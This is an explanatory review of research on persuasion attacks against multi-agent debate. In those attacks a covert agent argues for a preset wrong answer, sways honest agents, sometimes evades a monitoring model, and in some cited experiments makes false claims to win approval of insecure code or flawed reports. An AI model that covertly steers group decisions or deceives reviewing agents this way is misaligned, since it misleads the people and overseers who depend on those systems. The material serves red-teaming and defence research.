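# Persuasion attacks on multi-agent debate between language models, and defence by independent evidence

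## What is a multi-agent debate, and what does it mean to steer one by persuasion?

In multi-agent debate, several language models (programs that produce text in reply to text) answer the same question, read one another's answers and arguments, and revise their own over one or more rounds. A fixed rule then combines the final answers into a single group answer. Researchers call each participant an agent, meaning a running copy of a model with its own instructions and its own record of the conversation. The agents can run on the same model or on different ones. The process resembles a human committee, whose members compare their working and catch mistakes that each would have missed alone.

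Research on multi-agent debate is recent. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveys 141 studies, of which 14 are from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, although the search ended in July 2025. Most of this work uses general-knowledge questions and mathematics, where correctness is easy to score. The survey also lists medical diagnosis, fact-checking, the detection of fake news and phishing, and legal argument. In most of these applied fields, designers add debate to reduce errors or make a system more trustworthy, so a wrong group answer defeats that purpose.

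These benefits depend on every participant being honest, an assumption that *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) describes as rarely questioned. A participant with a different aim can use the same exchange of arguments to pull the group towards a wrong answer.

### The standard protocol

Most later work builds on a procedure from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024), which first circulated in 2023.

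1. Each agent receives the question and answers it independently, with its reasoning.
2. The system copies the other agents' responses into each agent's conversation and asks for an updated answer that takes them into account.
3. The second step repeats for a set number of rounds, each time with the latest responses.
4. If the agents still disagree at the end, the majority answer becomes the group's answer.

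Papers number debate rounds differently. The independent answers are round one in some papers, so a "three-round" debate contains two exchanges of arguments, and round zero in others.

In one transcript in the paper, two agents work out how many gems are in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent immediately got the right total, 595. The other set up the algebra wrongly, resorted to trial and error, and answered 225. After seeing its partner's working, it corrected the number of rubies to 140 but made a new mistake with the emeralds and answered 560. In the next round, it changed its answer to 595.

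Du and colleagues had three copies of ChatGPT-3.5 debate for two rounds. Accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 67% for a single agent to about 82%, and on grade-school mathematics from 77% to 85%. When several agents voted without debating, accuracy was 75% and 81% respectively. Debate was therefore more accurate than voting alone, though the difference on the grade-school problems is within the error margins. In some debates, every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still ended on the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not have done.

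Agents can gain from good arguments in a debate only if they are willing to change their minds, but that willingness also exposes them to bad arguments. Du and colleagues found their agents relatively "agreeable". They could make a debate longer by wording the prompt so that a model trusted its own output more, or shorter by wording it so that the model trusted its output less.

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of security tests for debate, describes the same procedure in three stages (propose, debate, decide). Each response contains an answer, the reasoning for it, and the evidence that the agent reports. The agents exchange these responses but do not automatically share the raw output of their searches or tools. When an agent writes that a document supports its view, the others may therefore see only its report of the document.

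### Turning several answers into one

An aggregation rule converts the agents' answers into one group answer. The simplest is majority vote. *L-MAD* (2026), a comparison of debate designs for legal reasoning, separates voting rules from consensus rules. A consensus rule pushes the agents to negotiate until agreement passes a preset threshold, and the group has no answer before then. Under a voting rule, the agents can keep separate lines of reasoning until the end of the debate, then vote by naming one answer or ranking the candidates.

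A system may skip the debate if its agents already agree. In *MediHive*, a system for medical questions, the agents first post independent answers and debate only if no answer has a large majority, such as 80%. At that threshold, one dissenter in a group of four is enough to start a debate.

A rule can also give some answers more weight than others, for example according to stated confidence. This is how sure an agent says it is, either as a number ("90%") or in words ("almost certainly"). Whether stated confidence deserves any weight depends on calibration, which is how well an agent's confidence matches its accuracy. If an agent is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Calibration can't be judged from a single message, only from many answers. Du and colleagues warned that language models can invent facts confidently, and a deceptive participant can state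 any confidence level.

Some designs hand the decision to a judge, a separate agent that reads the exchange and picks or composes the final answer. Motger and colleagues found a judge in 38% of the designs they surveyed. Designers of judged debates often assign the debaters fixed sides. In one set-up in the survey, one debater argues for the correct answer and the other for the strongest incorrect one. The judge can then expect both debaters to argue for their assigned side and at least one of them to be wrong. These debaters have no vote, whereas in the protocol of Du and colleagues every agent argues, listens and votes, and treats the others as collaborators on the same problem. An agent that changes its answer in that protocol also changes what it argues, so from the next round on it gives the others reasons for its new answer.

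### The persuader

An honest agent is a participant that tries to give the correct answer, though it can be wrong. A persuader is a participant that secretly argues for a wrong answer chosen in advance, called the target answer. It uses only the messages and votes that the protocol gives to every member.

*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what such a participant can and cannot do, borrowing the notion of an insider from computer security. Like any other member, the insider sees the question, its own instructions, and the earlier messages and answers of the agents connected to it. It can influence the other agents only through the message it sends and the answer it declares in each round. It cannot rewrite their instructions, change their weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour), look into their internal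 states, or interfere with the channels that carry messages.

Ju and colleagues' insider knows what every member knows: how many agents take part, which agents see whose messages and how the protocol works. It also knows the honest agents' instructions and has transcripts of earlier debates. An outsider who joined for a single question would know less, so the results for this insider apply to a well-informed attacker.

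*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) considers agents that belong to different organisations and work together on a task. One agent may become a persuader because its owner wants a different outcome from the rest. In the experiments, the researchers assign one agent a wrong answer to defend. The honest agents see only the messages, so the origin of the persuader's goal makes no difference to them.

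A persuader can affect the result in two ways, which studies do not always separate. It casts a wrong vote, which counts against the correct answer even if no other agent is swayed by its arguments. It can also cause a harmful revision, in which another agent changes its answer to a wrong one. Only this second effect is persuasion in the strict sense. Amayuelas and colleagues count the persuader's vote in the majority. Ju and colleagues take the majority among the honest agents alone, so any loss of accuracy must come from the honest agents' answers.

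Poor arguments can persuade other agents even when no agent has a hidden goal. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, the model that changed its own verdict least often was among the least accurate of the three, but another model cited its reasoning 324 times when changing a verdict.

In distributed computing, the older term "Byzantine fault" describes a participant that may behave arbitrarily or maliciously. It may stop responding, send nonsense, or equivocate, which means telling different members different things. Liu and colleagues include equivocation among their tests. A persuader is a narrow case because it follows the protocol, and it cannot equivocate in the standard protocol, where everyone receives the same text from it.

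### How persuasion differs from injection and tampering

Persuasion differs from prompt injection, the best-known attack on systems built from language models, in which an attacker plants a command in text that a model is meant only to read. The model may obey the command because it receives its instructions and the text it reads as one stream. Liu and colleagues test debates with commands attached to the question, to a file or an email, and to the description of a tool. They also plant poisoned documents in the databases that agents search. In a separate test, they corrupt the orchestrator, the component that hands out the question, passes messages between agents and collects their answers. An attacker who controls the orchestrator can ignore the debate and return any answer.

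The comparison includes two further attacks. One uses adversarial token strings, which are sequences of characters, often meaningless to people, chosen to push a model towards a particular output. The other, message tampering, changes an honest agent's message before the other agents receive it.

Each of these attacks tends to leave a trace that a defence can look for. An injected command is an order in a place where only data belong. Many adversarial strings read as gibberish, so a defence can flag them by measuring how improbable the text is. A digital signature reveals whether someone altered a message in transit. The persuader's message has no such trace, because it consists of claims and reasons in fluent prose, as the protocol requires of every member, and arrives exactly as its sender wrote it. Its defect is that its conclusion is false, which is equally true of a message from an honest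 agent that has made a mistake. Filtering out every wrong argument would require already knowing the answer that the group is debating to find.

Filters built to handle untrustworthy members seem more relevant here than those built to catch injected commands. Ju and colleagues tried three of the former and recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

In practice the categories can overlap. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a poisoned document may reach one agent first, and it affects the others only if that agent includes the content in its own response. The other agents then see an ordinary-looking argument for a wrong answer, written by an agent that has no hidden goal. A filter on incoming documents might have stopped the poisoned document, but a filter that checks the agents' messages for commands might not detect the resulting argument.

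### A debate about buffer overflows

Amayuelas and colleagues print one of their debates in an appendix. All three agents run on GPT-3.5-Turbo, and one is the persuader. The question, from the widely used multiple-choice test MMLU, is why programs written in C and C++ are prone to buffer overflow. A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program reserves for data. It overflows when the program writes more data than the buffer can hold, and the excess overwrites the memory next to it.

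Option A, the correct answer, is that the languages' ready-made functions do not check the length of the text they handle. Option B, the persuader's target answer, is that external memory lacks a storage check. The other two options, about processing power and databases, play no part in the debate.

| Round | Persuader | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | A | B |
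| 3 | B | B | B | B |

In the first round both honest agents chose A and gave sound reasons. Agent 1 named C functions that copy text into a buffer without checking whether it fits. The persuader conceded this fact, raised a counter-argument and concluded that the answer was B.

Agent 1 switched from A to B in the second round, even though two of the three explanations it had, including its own, supported A. It said B was the more encompassing answer given the broader context. Agent 2 reviewed the same explanations and stayed with A. In the same round, the persuader again argued for B as the more encompassing reason.

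By the third round, both of the other agents were arguing for B. Agent 2 then switched to B as well, explaining that it had weighed specific causes against general ones. The debate ended with all three agents agreeing on the wrong answer.

No one in the printed transcript, which was shortened for readability, refutes the fact that made A correct. The agents drifted from what causes overflows to which option sounds more general, and B isn't more general anyway, since an overflow happens in the program's working memory and has nothing to do with external storage. Agent 2 also faced less opposition than it seemed, because two agents supported B but the case for it came from one participant. The number of separate origins behind a set of arguments is called its source diversity, and here it was one, however many agents repeated the case.

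As in the treasure-chest debate, an agent reads a colleague's reasoning and revises its answer, and the group converges. But in that debate, the agent with the wrong total could redo the subtraction of 35 from 175. The functions' documentation would settle the C question about as conclusively, but the agents couldn't look anything up, so they had to weigh one piece of prose against another.

This transcript cannot show how often groups change their answers in this way, because Amayuelas and colleagues chose it as an example of a successful attack and it uses GPT-3.5-Turbo, now an old model. Across their experiments, they report that group accuracy fell by 10% to almost 40%. Liu and colleagues had three colluding agents out of five, but saw only about 3% of the initially correct honest agents switch to a wrong answer.

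## How much can one persuasive agent change a group's answer?

The accuracy losses of 10% to almost 40% that Amayuelas and colleagues report include the effect of the persuader's own wrong vote, whereas the 3% that Liu and colleagues saw counts only switches. A group can lose a lot of accuracy without any honest agent switching, so it helps to know how much the wrong vote alone lowers accuracy.

### The cost of one wrong vote

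Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of three honest agents is right with probability p, whatever the others answer. The majority is right if all three agents are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). These add up to 3p² − 2p³. If each agent is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 1.92 − 1.024 = 89.6% of the time.

If one of the three agents is replaced with one that is always wrong, the majority is correct only when both remaining agents are right, which has probability p², or 64%. Amayuelas and colleagues work through this example in an appendix. The group's accuracy falls by 25.6 percentage points before the agents exchange any messages, leaving it below the 80% that one honest agent would achieve alone.

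In general the loss is 2p²(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of each honest agent. It peaks at just under 30 points when the honest agents are right two-thirds of the time, and shrinks to 9 points when they are right 95% of the time. The loss also depends on which agent the persuader replaces. An honest group whose agents are 75%, 80% and 85% accurate scores 89.75%. If the persuader replaces the most accurate agent, the group scores 60%.

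The same reasoning extends to larger groups. For agents that are 80% accurate:

| Agents in the group | All honest | One always wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 64.0% | 25.6 points |
| 5 | 94.2% | 81.9% | 12.3 points |
| 7 | 96.7% | 90.1% | 6.6 points |

The formula assumes that the agents err independently, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, two honest agents always give the same answer. They then outvote the persuader whenever they are right, and the group scores 80% with or without it. Real groups fall somewhere in between. When Amayuelas and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the honest agents' first answers were right 61.6% of the time. Independent errors would make both of them right on only 38% of questions, yet the majority was right on 55.6%, even with the persuader voting. (The persuader helped a little, because it slipped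 and gave the correct answer in 18% of first rounds.)

None of this involves persuasion. To test whether the arguments have any effect, researchers have to exclude the persuader's vote or compare the group's answers before and after the agents read one another's responses.

### Debates between models from 2024

Amayuelas and colleagues compared agents' answers before and after debate. Each debate had three agents, one of them a persuader, and lasted three rounds, with two exchanges of arguments. All three agents ran on the same model. The study tested five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, and three smaller open models with 8 to 14 billion weights.

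The questions came from four multiple-choice sets. MMLU covers general knowledge, and TruthfulQA covers topics that many people hold false beliefs about. MedMCQA comes from medical entrance exams, and Scalr from questions put to the US Supreme Court. The researchers drew 100 questions from each set and repeated the evaluation five times.

Each cell in the table shows two changes from the first round to the last, in percentage points. The first is the change in the accuracy of the majority answer, and the second is the change in how often the honest agents' answers matched the persuader's.

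| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA | Scalr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 / +40.1 | −29.6 / +27.5 | −20.0 / +39.8 | −22.2 / +35.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 / +32.9 | −25.4 / +39.1 | −23.2 / +42.9 | −14.4 / +41.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 / +17.7 | −23.2 / +20.0 | −11.8 / +26.5 | −9.4 / +29.9 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 / +19.4 | −8.6 / +9.8 | −9.0 / +23.4 | −10.6 / +23.3 |
| GPT-4o | +2.6 / −10.4 | −6.0 / −10.0 | −5.6 / −4.7 | +8.8 / −5.9 |

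The first-round result already includes the persuader's vote, but no other agent has read its argument yet, so a later fall in accuracy comes mostly from honest agents changing their answers. For the first four models, accuracy clearly fell on every set of questions, and honest agents agreed with the persuader more as their own accuracy dropped. On TruthfulQA, the accuracy of honest GPT-3.5 agents fell by about half over two exchanges, from 55.5% in the first round to 28.3% in the last.

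The range of 10% to almost 40% comes from a different comparison, between the final round of a debate with a persuader and the final round of a debate in which everyone is honest. That gap includes the displaced vote and any improvement that an honest debate would have brought, so it measures the persuader's overall effect on the system rather than how persuasive its arguments are.

Unlike those of the other models, GPT-4o's honest agents agreed with the persuader less at the end than at the start on all four sets. The round-by-round figures suggest that this was because GPT-4o played the persuader badly at first, rather than because the honest agents saw through it. On MMLU, the persuader gave the correct answer, against its instructions, in 33% of first rounds and 16% of last rounds. A persuader that gives the correct answer usually agrees with the honest agents, so agreement would have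 fallen as these mistakes became rarer, even if no honest agent had changed its answer. The mistakes also became rarer on the other three sets.

The honest agents' own accuracy is a better guide. For GPT-4o, it fell from 85.0% to 83.5% on MMLU and from 66.6% to 65.3% on TruthfulQA. It fell by about 7 points on the medical questions and rose by 5 on the legal ones. So these agents held up well. But GPT-4o played both the honest agents and the persuasive one, so we can't tell from these results whether it was hard to persuade or just bad at persuading.

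Amayuelas and colleagues then tried to strengthen the persuader, using the two OpenAI models and TruthfulQA. In one version, called best-of-N, the persuader drafts several arguments and sends the one that another model rates as most convincing. The change in group accuracy became about 7 points worse for both models, going from +2.6 to −5.0 points for GPT-4o and from −25.6 to −32.4 for GPT-3.5. Agreement with the persuader hardly moved for GPT-4o, and for GPT-3.5 it rose by 10 points less than under the original attack, although more convincing arguments should have increased it.

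In the other version, the persuader received background text about the question. This made the attack about 2 points stronger for GPT-4o and 2 points weaker for GPT-3.5. Each run had 100 questions, so differences that small mean little.

They also varied the debate itself:

- **More rounds.** With up to nine rounds on TruthfulQA, the groups did not recover. Honest agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back.
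- **More agents.** In a group of two, accuracy was close to zero, because the persuader faced a single opponent. It rose as the group grew to six, but still fell from round to round by a similar proportion. This fits the arithmetic above. Extra members dilute the persuader's vote, but each of them also reads its message.
- **A warning.** The researchers told the honest agents that some participants might be trying to mislead them. This generally raised accuracy and lowered agreement with the persuader, though not for every model, and they concluded that a warning alone is insufficient.

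### A persuader that learned from earlier debates

The persuaders in those tests were ordinary models instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Ju and colleagues tested how much more damage a persuader does when it has learned from logged debates. They put three honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B into debates with a persuader running on Qwen3-4B, a model less than half their size. The persuader declared the target answer in every round, so only its arguments varied.

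The debates again ran for three rounds. The 400 test questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The researchers ran each question three times with different random seeds, for 1,200 debates per condition. They scored only the honest agents' final answers, so the displaced vote does not count toward the results.

Adding a persuader reduced the share of honest agents' answers that were right from 68.9% to 25.4%. The accuracy of the honest agents' majority answer fell by almost the same amount, from 69.1% to 25.6%.

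The persuader also steered the group towards a target answer it had chosen. In 68.5% of debates, the honest majority settled on the target answer and a separate monitoring model, reading the transcript, failed to identify the persuader. The total share that settled on the target answer is at least that high, since it also includes any debates where the monitor caught the persuader. The share of correct majorities fell by only 43.5 points, so in at least 25% of all debates the group chose the target answer but would have been wrong anyway, perhaps in many cases with a different wrong answer. For an attacker who wants a specific outcome, such as approval of one product, this steering matters as much as the drop in accuracy.

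Ju and colleagues ran earlier attacks on the same questions. A best-of-N method from Amayuelas and colleagues left the honest agents at 57.8%, and one from Kraidia and colleagues left them at 56.4%. The strongest earlier attack, a trained persuader by Bozdag and colleagues called P-RL, left them at 42.8%. P-RL runs on a smaller and older model, so the comparison with Ju and colleagues' own attack is not quite equal. On the kind of questions that P-RL had trained on, the two attacks were about equally effective.

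Most of the extra damage came from training the attacker. Without that training, the same 4-billion-parameter model lowered the honest agents' accuracy by only 8 points, to 61.0%. The full attack also chose among several drafts at each turn, as best-of-N does, but accuracy still fell to 31.9% without that step.

#### Was the panel too easy?

One of the three honest agents had instructions that made it "suggestible", while the other two were neutral. The suggestible agent can explain only part of the drop in accuracy. If all three were equally accurate to begin with, and the persuader always fooled the suggestible agent but never the neutral ones, the average would be two-thirds of 68.9%, or about 46%. For the average to fall to 25.4%, the neutral agents' accuracy must have fallen to about 38% or lower. A panel of three neutral agents would probably have lost less accuracy, but there is no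 reason to think it would have been safe.

Knowing the honest agents' instructions might also have helped the persuader. Ju and colleagues reworded those instructions and found the attack nearly as effective, so its success did not depend on the exact wording.

A third worry is that the persuader had learned tricks that work only on MMLU-Pro, so the researchers tested it on four sets of questions it had never seen, without training it further. The table gives the share of the honest agents' answers that were right.

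| Questions | No persuader | Untrained persuader | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 68.9% | 61.0% | 25.4% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 73.8% | 66.4% | 25.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 57.7% | 49.6% | 20.1% |
| LogiQA 2.0 (logical reasoning) | 74.8% | 65.7% | 22.3% |
| MedQA (medical licensing) | 84.0% | 80.3% | 33.7% |

The attack removed between 60% and 70% of the correct answers on each unseen set. On the science questions, which have four or five options, the honest agents ended up about as accurate as random guessing. High initial accuracy gave little protection, since the group began at 84% on the medical questions and lost 50 percentage points.

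#### Other models under attack

All of these debates used one model for the honest agents. Ju and colleagues tested other models only in a different task, a numerical consensus game. The agents start at random positions on a line from 0 to 20 and try to gather at a single position within ten rounds. The insider, trained separately for this game, tries to stop them. No position is correct, so the game measures disruption and provides only indirect evidence about wrong answers.

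With Qwen3.5-9B agents, the group reached consensus in 45.8% of games without an attack and 14.0% with one. The effect varied across six other models. With Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested, consensus fell from 95.5% to 20.7%, and with Qwen2.5-14B it fell from 96.8% to 52.7%. It fell least with Gemma-3-12B, from 94.1% to 75.3%. That drop is weak evidence of persuasion, because a participant that moved to random positions also lowered consensus among the Gemma agents, to 78.5%.

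The attack also works on models it was not trained against. Its effect varies widely between them, and neither model size nor skill at the game explains the variation.

### Frontier models, two at a time

Most of the evidence on larger and more recent models comes from a different kind of experiment. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one agent tried to change another's behaviour in five realistic settings. The influencing agents ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some pairs showed an effect of exactly zero, but whether this is good news for debate depends on what the numbers measure.

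In three of the settings, the influencing agent submits a request that should be rejected, and a reviewing agent with access to the relevant documents approves or rejects it. The request may be a plan that conflicts with a privacy policy, code with a security flaw, or a research report that departs from its registered protocol. In the other two settings, the agents are peers. They either negotiate a meeting time for their users or work side by side on a research problem, where one agent secretly tries to steer the other in an unproductive direction.

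Each reported effect is the difference between runs in which the influencing agent is instructed to persuade and runs in which it is not. For the reviews, the effect is the change in approval rate, so 0.40 means the reviewer approved 40 percentage points more often. For the research task, it is the change in how often the other agent substantially altered its direction, as judged by a grading model. For the negotiation, it is the change in a score between 0 and 1. None of these effects measures accuracy on a set of questions, so they are not directly comparable with the figures from Ju and colleagues.

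The exact zeros in the review settings occur in four of the 54 combinations of two models and a task. In all four, the reviewer approved nothing in either set of runs. For example, Gemma 4 31B refused Grok 4.20 in all 300 attempts in the privacy review, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused Claude Opus 4.6 in all 100 attempts in the report review. A standard rule of thumb for events that never occur puts the true approval rates below about 1% and 3% respectively, with 95% confidence.

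But this resistance depended on the pair of models and the task. The Gemma reviewer that Grok never persuaded in the privacy review approved 46 percentage points more often when Claude Opus 4.6 was the persuader. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected all of Opus's flawed reports but approved Opus's insecure code 57 percentage points more often under persuasion.

Of the 50 combinations with at least one approval, 29 showed a statistically significant rise and one a significant fall. Averaged over all three review settings, persuasion raised the approval rate by 18.9 points. Two features of the design complicate that figure:

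1. Runs with persuasion continued after a rejection, while the comparison runs stopped at the first decision. Some of the rise may come from asking more than once.
2. The influencing agents had orders not to invent facts, but 57% of the persuasion transcripts contained a false claim. When Smith and colleagues kept only runs that followed the instructions, the effect was almost unchanged, at 17.7 points.

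A persuader in a debate has no such orders and can make up whatever supports its false conclusion. The condition in which Smith and colleagues told the agent to deceive may therefore be the closer match to a debate, and approvals rose by 31.2 points in that condition.

The research task is the closest to a debate, because the two agents are colleagues and neither has authority over the other. Persuasion raised the rate at which the other agent changed direction by an average of 21.4 percentage points. The effect varied widely and depended heavily on which model was doing the persuading. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the rate by 67 points when working with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while GPT-5.4 had no measurable effect on Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.4 Mini never diverted Sonnet.

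In the negotiation, the average effect of persuasion was also close to zero, because failed negotiations cancelled out the persuaders' gains, not because of resistance. Persuading agents got their preferred meeting time in 36.3% of runs, compared with 2.7% without persuasion. But another 34.9% ended with no meeting, often because the persuader had turned down a compromise.

In all five settings, one agent tried to persuade one target. In a debate, an honest agent also hears from other honest agents, who may back it up when it is right. But they may also give way first and add to the pressure on it, as happened in the debate about buffer overflows. Experiments on pairs can't measure which effect is stronger in a group.

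### What happens when nobody argues back

In *Debate to Deceive*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) target a single fact-checking model rather than a debating group, so no other honest agents take part. Two agents argue opposite sides of a factual claim to produce a misleading passage. The fact-checker, a separate model, then receives the claim and the passage and returns a verdict without seeing a reply from the other side.

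The attack produced the false verdict every time on three small models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B) and 88% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. On the larger Qwen3-32B, it succeeded an average of 98.8% of the time across general, medical, climate and scientific claims.

To check whether the fact-checker knew the answers in the first place, Huang and colleagues showed it some of the claims with no passage attached. They estimate that it would have given the attacker's preferred verdict without a passage in about 23.5% of trials. Excluding those trials left the success rate at 99.0%. Across all 1,600 attacks, half of them on a fact-checker with a defence in place, 13 passages failed to change the verdict. Another 11 attacks failed because the model writing the passage declined to argue for an obvious falsehood about health.

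This result is closer to an upper limit on what a well-written false argument can do to a model that has nothing else to go on. It doesn't show that a persuader wins 99% of debates, because the fact-checker is meant to follow the evidence it is given, and the false passage is supplied as that evidence. The losses in the debates of Ju and colleagues were heavy but fell short of this limit, so the honest agents' own reasoning and each other's arguments may have helped.

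### How far the results carry over to frontier models

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are harder to fool. GPT-4o's steadiness in 2024 suggests that they are, although it was also a weak persuader, which makes the result harder to interpret. In the consensus game, however, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was harmed far more than the 14-billion-parameter one, and Huang and colleagues' fact-checker was no more resistant than its predecessors despite being several times larger. All of these models are small by the standards of 2026.

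Smith and colleagues used leading models as persuaders, but the target agents in the reviews and negotiations ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 Mini. Two of these are small models, and none is its developer's strongest. The results therefore show that leading models can persuade some capable models, but not how a panel made up entirely of the strongest models would fare.

The larger gap is that neither Smith and colleagues nor Ju and colleagues tested a trained persuader against frontier models in a debate. Every persuader in Smith and colleagues' experiments worked from instructions alone. In Ju and colleagues' tests, an untrained persuader lowered the honest agents' scores by 4 to 9 points, depending on the questions, while the full attack, with a trained persuader, lowered them by 38 to 53. Nobody yet knows whether training would multiply the effect as much against frontier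 models. Training such a persuader would require records of how those models behave in debates, which a member of the group would have.

The fall from 68.9% to 25.4% came from a well-prepared persuader facing a panel of small models whose behaviour it had studied, so it should not be used to forecast a debate among frontier models. The vulnerability itself may not be limited to small models, since argument swayed Claude Sonnet 4.6 on insecure code even when it had a policy and test results to check against. An operator would have to measure how much a given frontier panel would lose, using the actual models and task, because the same pair of models went from no effect to 57 points when only the task changed.

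## Why do honest agents give up correct answers?

An honest agent may switch to a wrong answer because an argument convinced it, because the speaker seemed reliable or wrote at length, or because most of the group appeared to agree. These causes occur together in real debates. In one round of the debate about buffer overflows, Agent 2 faced a wrong argument, a two-to-one majority and a second agent repeating the persuader's case. The transcript can't show which of these changed Agent 2's answer, so researchers have tried to vary one feature of the messages at a time.

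### Do the other agents' messages cause the change?

Language models sometimes change an answer simply because they are asked again. To separate this effect from the influence of other agents, *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with no hidden goals on the same questions under two conditions. In one, three copies of a model held a standard debate. In the other, called reflection, each copy received the same prompts without the other agents' responses and revised its answer alone for the same number of rounds. The study used three open models with 8 to 10 billion weights and 2,400 questions on knowledge, moral judgement and safety.

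To find out when an agent settles on its new answer, the researchers took responses that ended in a changed answer, cut them off before the agent had written any reasoning, and forced it to choose at that point. The table shows how often the forced choice matched the agent's answer in the full response.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
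| Reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

About half or more of the changes in debate were therefore in place before the agent began its explanation. When Agent 1 explained that option B was more encompassing, it may have been justifying a switch it had already made. The later reasoning can still matter, since between a third and a half of the changes were not yet predictable at the cut-off. The early choice is also easily disrupted. When the researchers inserted reasoning that Qwen had written for an unrelated question, the gap between debate and reflection shrank from 43 percentage points to under 5.

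Batra and colleagues also tested whether other agents' messages influence a model through attention, the mechanism that lets it draw on earlier parts of a text as it processes later ones. They blocked all attention to messages from agents that disagreed, then measured how much of those messages' influence disappeared. The block removed all of the influence in Llama and Gemma, and 80% in Qwen. The rest probably passed through the running summary that most of Qwen's layers use to carry information forward, which an attention block doesn't affect. A monitor that tracked only attention would miss some of the influence in a model like Qwen.

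These tests show that reading the other agents' messages causes many of the changes, but they do not show what about the messages causes them.

### The argument itself

The clearest evidence from a full debate comes from Ju and colleagues, whose persuader did much more damage after training, even when it didn't choose among drafts. It declared the target answer in every round both before and after training, so only the text of its arguments can explain the difference, though that text could have changed in many ways at once.

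Batra and colleagues showed some agents only another agent's final answer, and others only its reasoning, with the line stating the answer removed. They then measured the ratio of the probability the reader gave the other agent's answer to the probability it gave its own previous answer. On Qwen, the bare answer multiplied this ratio by about 1.8 and the reasoning by about 3.7 (the paper reports the logarithms, 0.59 and 1.31). Reasoning also had the larger effect on Gemma.

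However, deleting the last line does not fully remove the conclusion, because the answer usually also appears earlier in the reasoning. The larger effect could come from the logic, the extra length, or seeing the conclusion several times.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested these possibilities more directly in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, using pairs of models. The target model had already answered a general-knowledge question correctly, and the persuader argued for a wrong option. Several persuaders were reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. When a persuader sent this working with its argument, targets adopted the wrong answer 21 percentage points more often on average. Reasoning that the target could not see brought no such gain. In three models whose reasoning could be switched on and off, switching on this hidden reasoning changed the persuasion rate by −8.7,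 −2.4 and +1.7 points.

The researchers then replaced the working with other text. All but the last of the substitutes below matched the original in length.

| Sent along with the argument | Targets that adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own working | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random word fragments | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
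| Another model's working on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding added 16 points, compared with 19.5 for real working, and repeating the conclusion added more than either. An analysis of attention also showed that targets attended mainly to conclusions and confident phrases rather than to explanatory steps, and persuasion fell sharply when the researchers masked the words that drew the most attention. Content still had some effect, though. Another model's working made the argument less convincing than no working at all, probably because it was flawed or contradicted what the persuader was arguing.

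#### Errors that are hard to spot

The plausibility of the target answer matters too. Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, paired a leader agent, which alone made the decision, with an adviser that secretly argued for a wrong solution. The main problem was to calculate how much pressure water loses as it flows slowly through a pipe. The formula needs a friction factor, which is 64 divided by the Reynolds number. The adviser insisted on 25 instead of 64, which changes the answer from 0.32 pascals to 0.125.

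When both agents ran on GPT-4o mini, the leader rejected the wrong answer in only 47% of trials, even though its instructions warned it about misleading advice. Without the warning, it accepted the wrong answer every time. Each condition had at least 30 trials, so modest differences between conditions could be due to chance.

The researchers changed the error while keeping the problem the same. In a calculation of how far a beam bends, the adviser sometimes used the formula for a beam with a square or triangular cross-section, and the leader accepted this in fewer than 10% of trials. It accepted the error significantly more often when the adviser used the right kind of formula with the axes swapped. In basic mathematics, the leader accepted a wrong division result in half the trials because it looked like a rounding difference. For the other three mathematics problems, which included matrix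 multiplication, the rate was below 15%.

#### Do true arguments have an advantage?

If agents respond to the merits of an argument, they should yield more readily to correct arguments than to false ones. GPT-4o did so in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), during three turns of persuasion on MMLU-Pro questions. It gave up 85% of its wrong answers when the persuasion favoured the right answer, and 51% of its right answers when the persuasion favoured a wrong one. Some of this gap may be due to the model's confidence rather than the merits of the arguments, because a model is likely to be less sure of the answers it gets wrong.

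The same model never accepted the false friction factor in the engineering study, where the question involved a standard formula. That result did not predict how well it would resist persuasion on harder questions.

### Does the listener do its own working?

An agent that works through a problem can compare a false argument with its own working. Zhao and colleagues found that targets adopted the wrong answer less often when explicit reasoning was switched on. The rate fell by an average of 3.4 points when persuaders sent only an argument and 10.4 points when they also sent their working. Explicit reasoning thus helps both the target and the persuader, but it helps the persuader only if the target reads the persuader's working.

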